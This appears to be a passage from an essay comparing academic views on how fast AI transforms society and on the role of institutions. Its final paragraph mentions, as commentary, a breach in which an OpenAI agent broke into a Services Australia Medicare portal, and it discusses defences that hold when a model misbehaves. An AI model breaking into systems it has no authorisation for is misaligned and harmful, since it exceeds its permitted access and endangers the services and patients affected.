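Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also put institutions at the centre, but they take the technology more seriously than Vertesi and colleagues do. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives see the power but overlook the bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing down the technology. Others see the bottlenecks and want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously.

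Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe.

Like boyd, Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued for treating AI like electricity or the internet, which were "normal" and still changed the world. Vertesi and colleagues cite it to support the claim that superintelligence distracts people from present problems. But in 2026 Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. Because a measurement can show that a forecast was wrong, this plan is better understood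 as a way to test a prediction than as what Vertesi and colleagues might call the inevitability decoy.

Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that needs reform, while Vertesi and colleagues emphasise how technology companies are remaking institutions to suit themselves. Both can be right about different institutions. Better procedures would help an agency that is slow to answer email, but a regulator that depends on the companies it oversees needs more independence.

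The Medicare breach exposes a weakness in the argument about bottlenecks. A hospital has to adopt an AI tool before its patients can benefit, so slow institutions delay the benefits. But OpenAI's agent could break into the portal without anyone in Australia adopting it, and institutions slowed only the response. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this when they call for resilience, meaning defences that work even if a model misbehaves. Services Australia could repair the flaw in its own server without understanding how OpenAI trained its agent, and the repair would also have kept out a human attacker.
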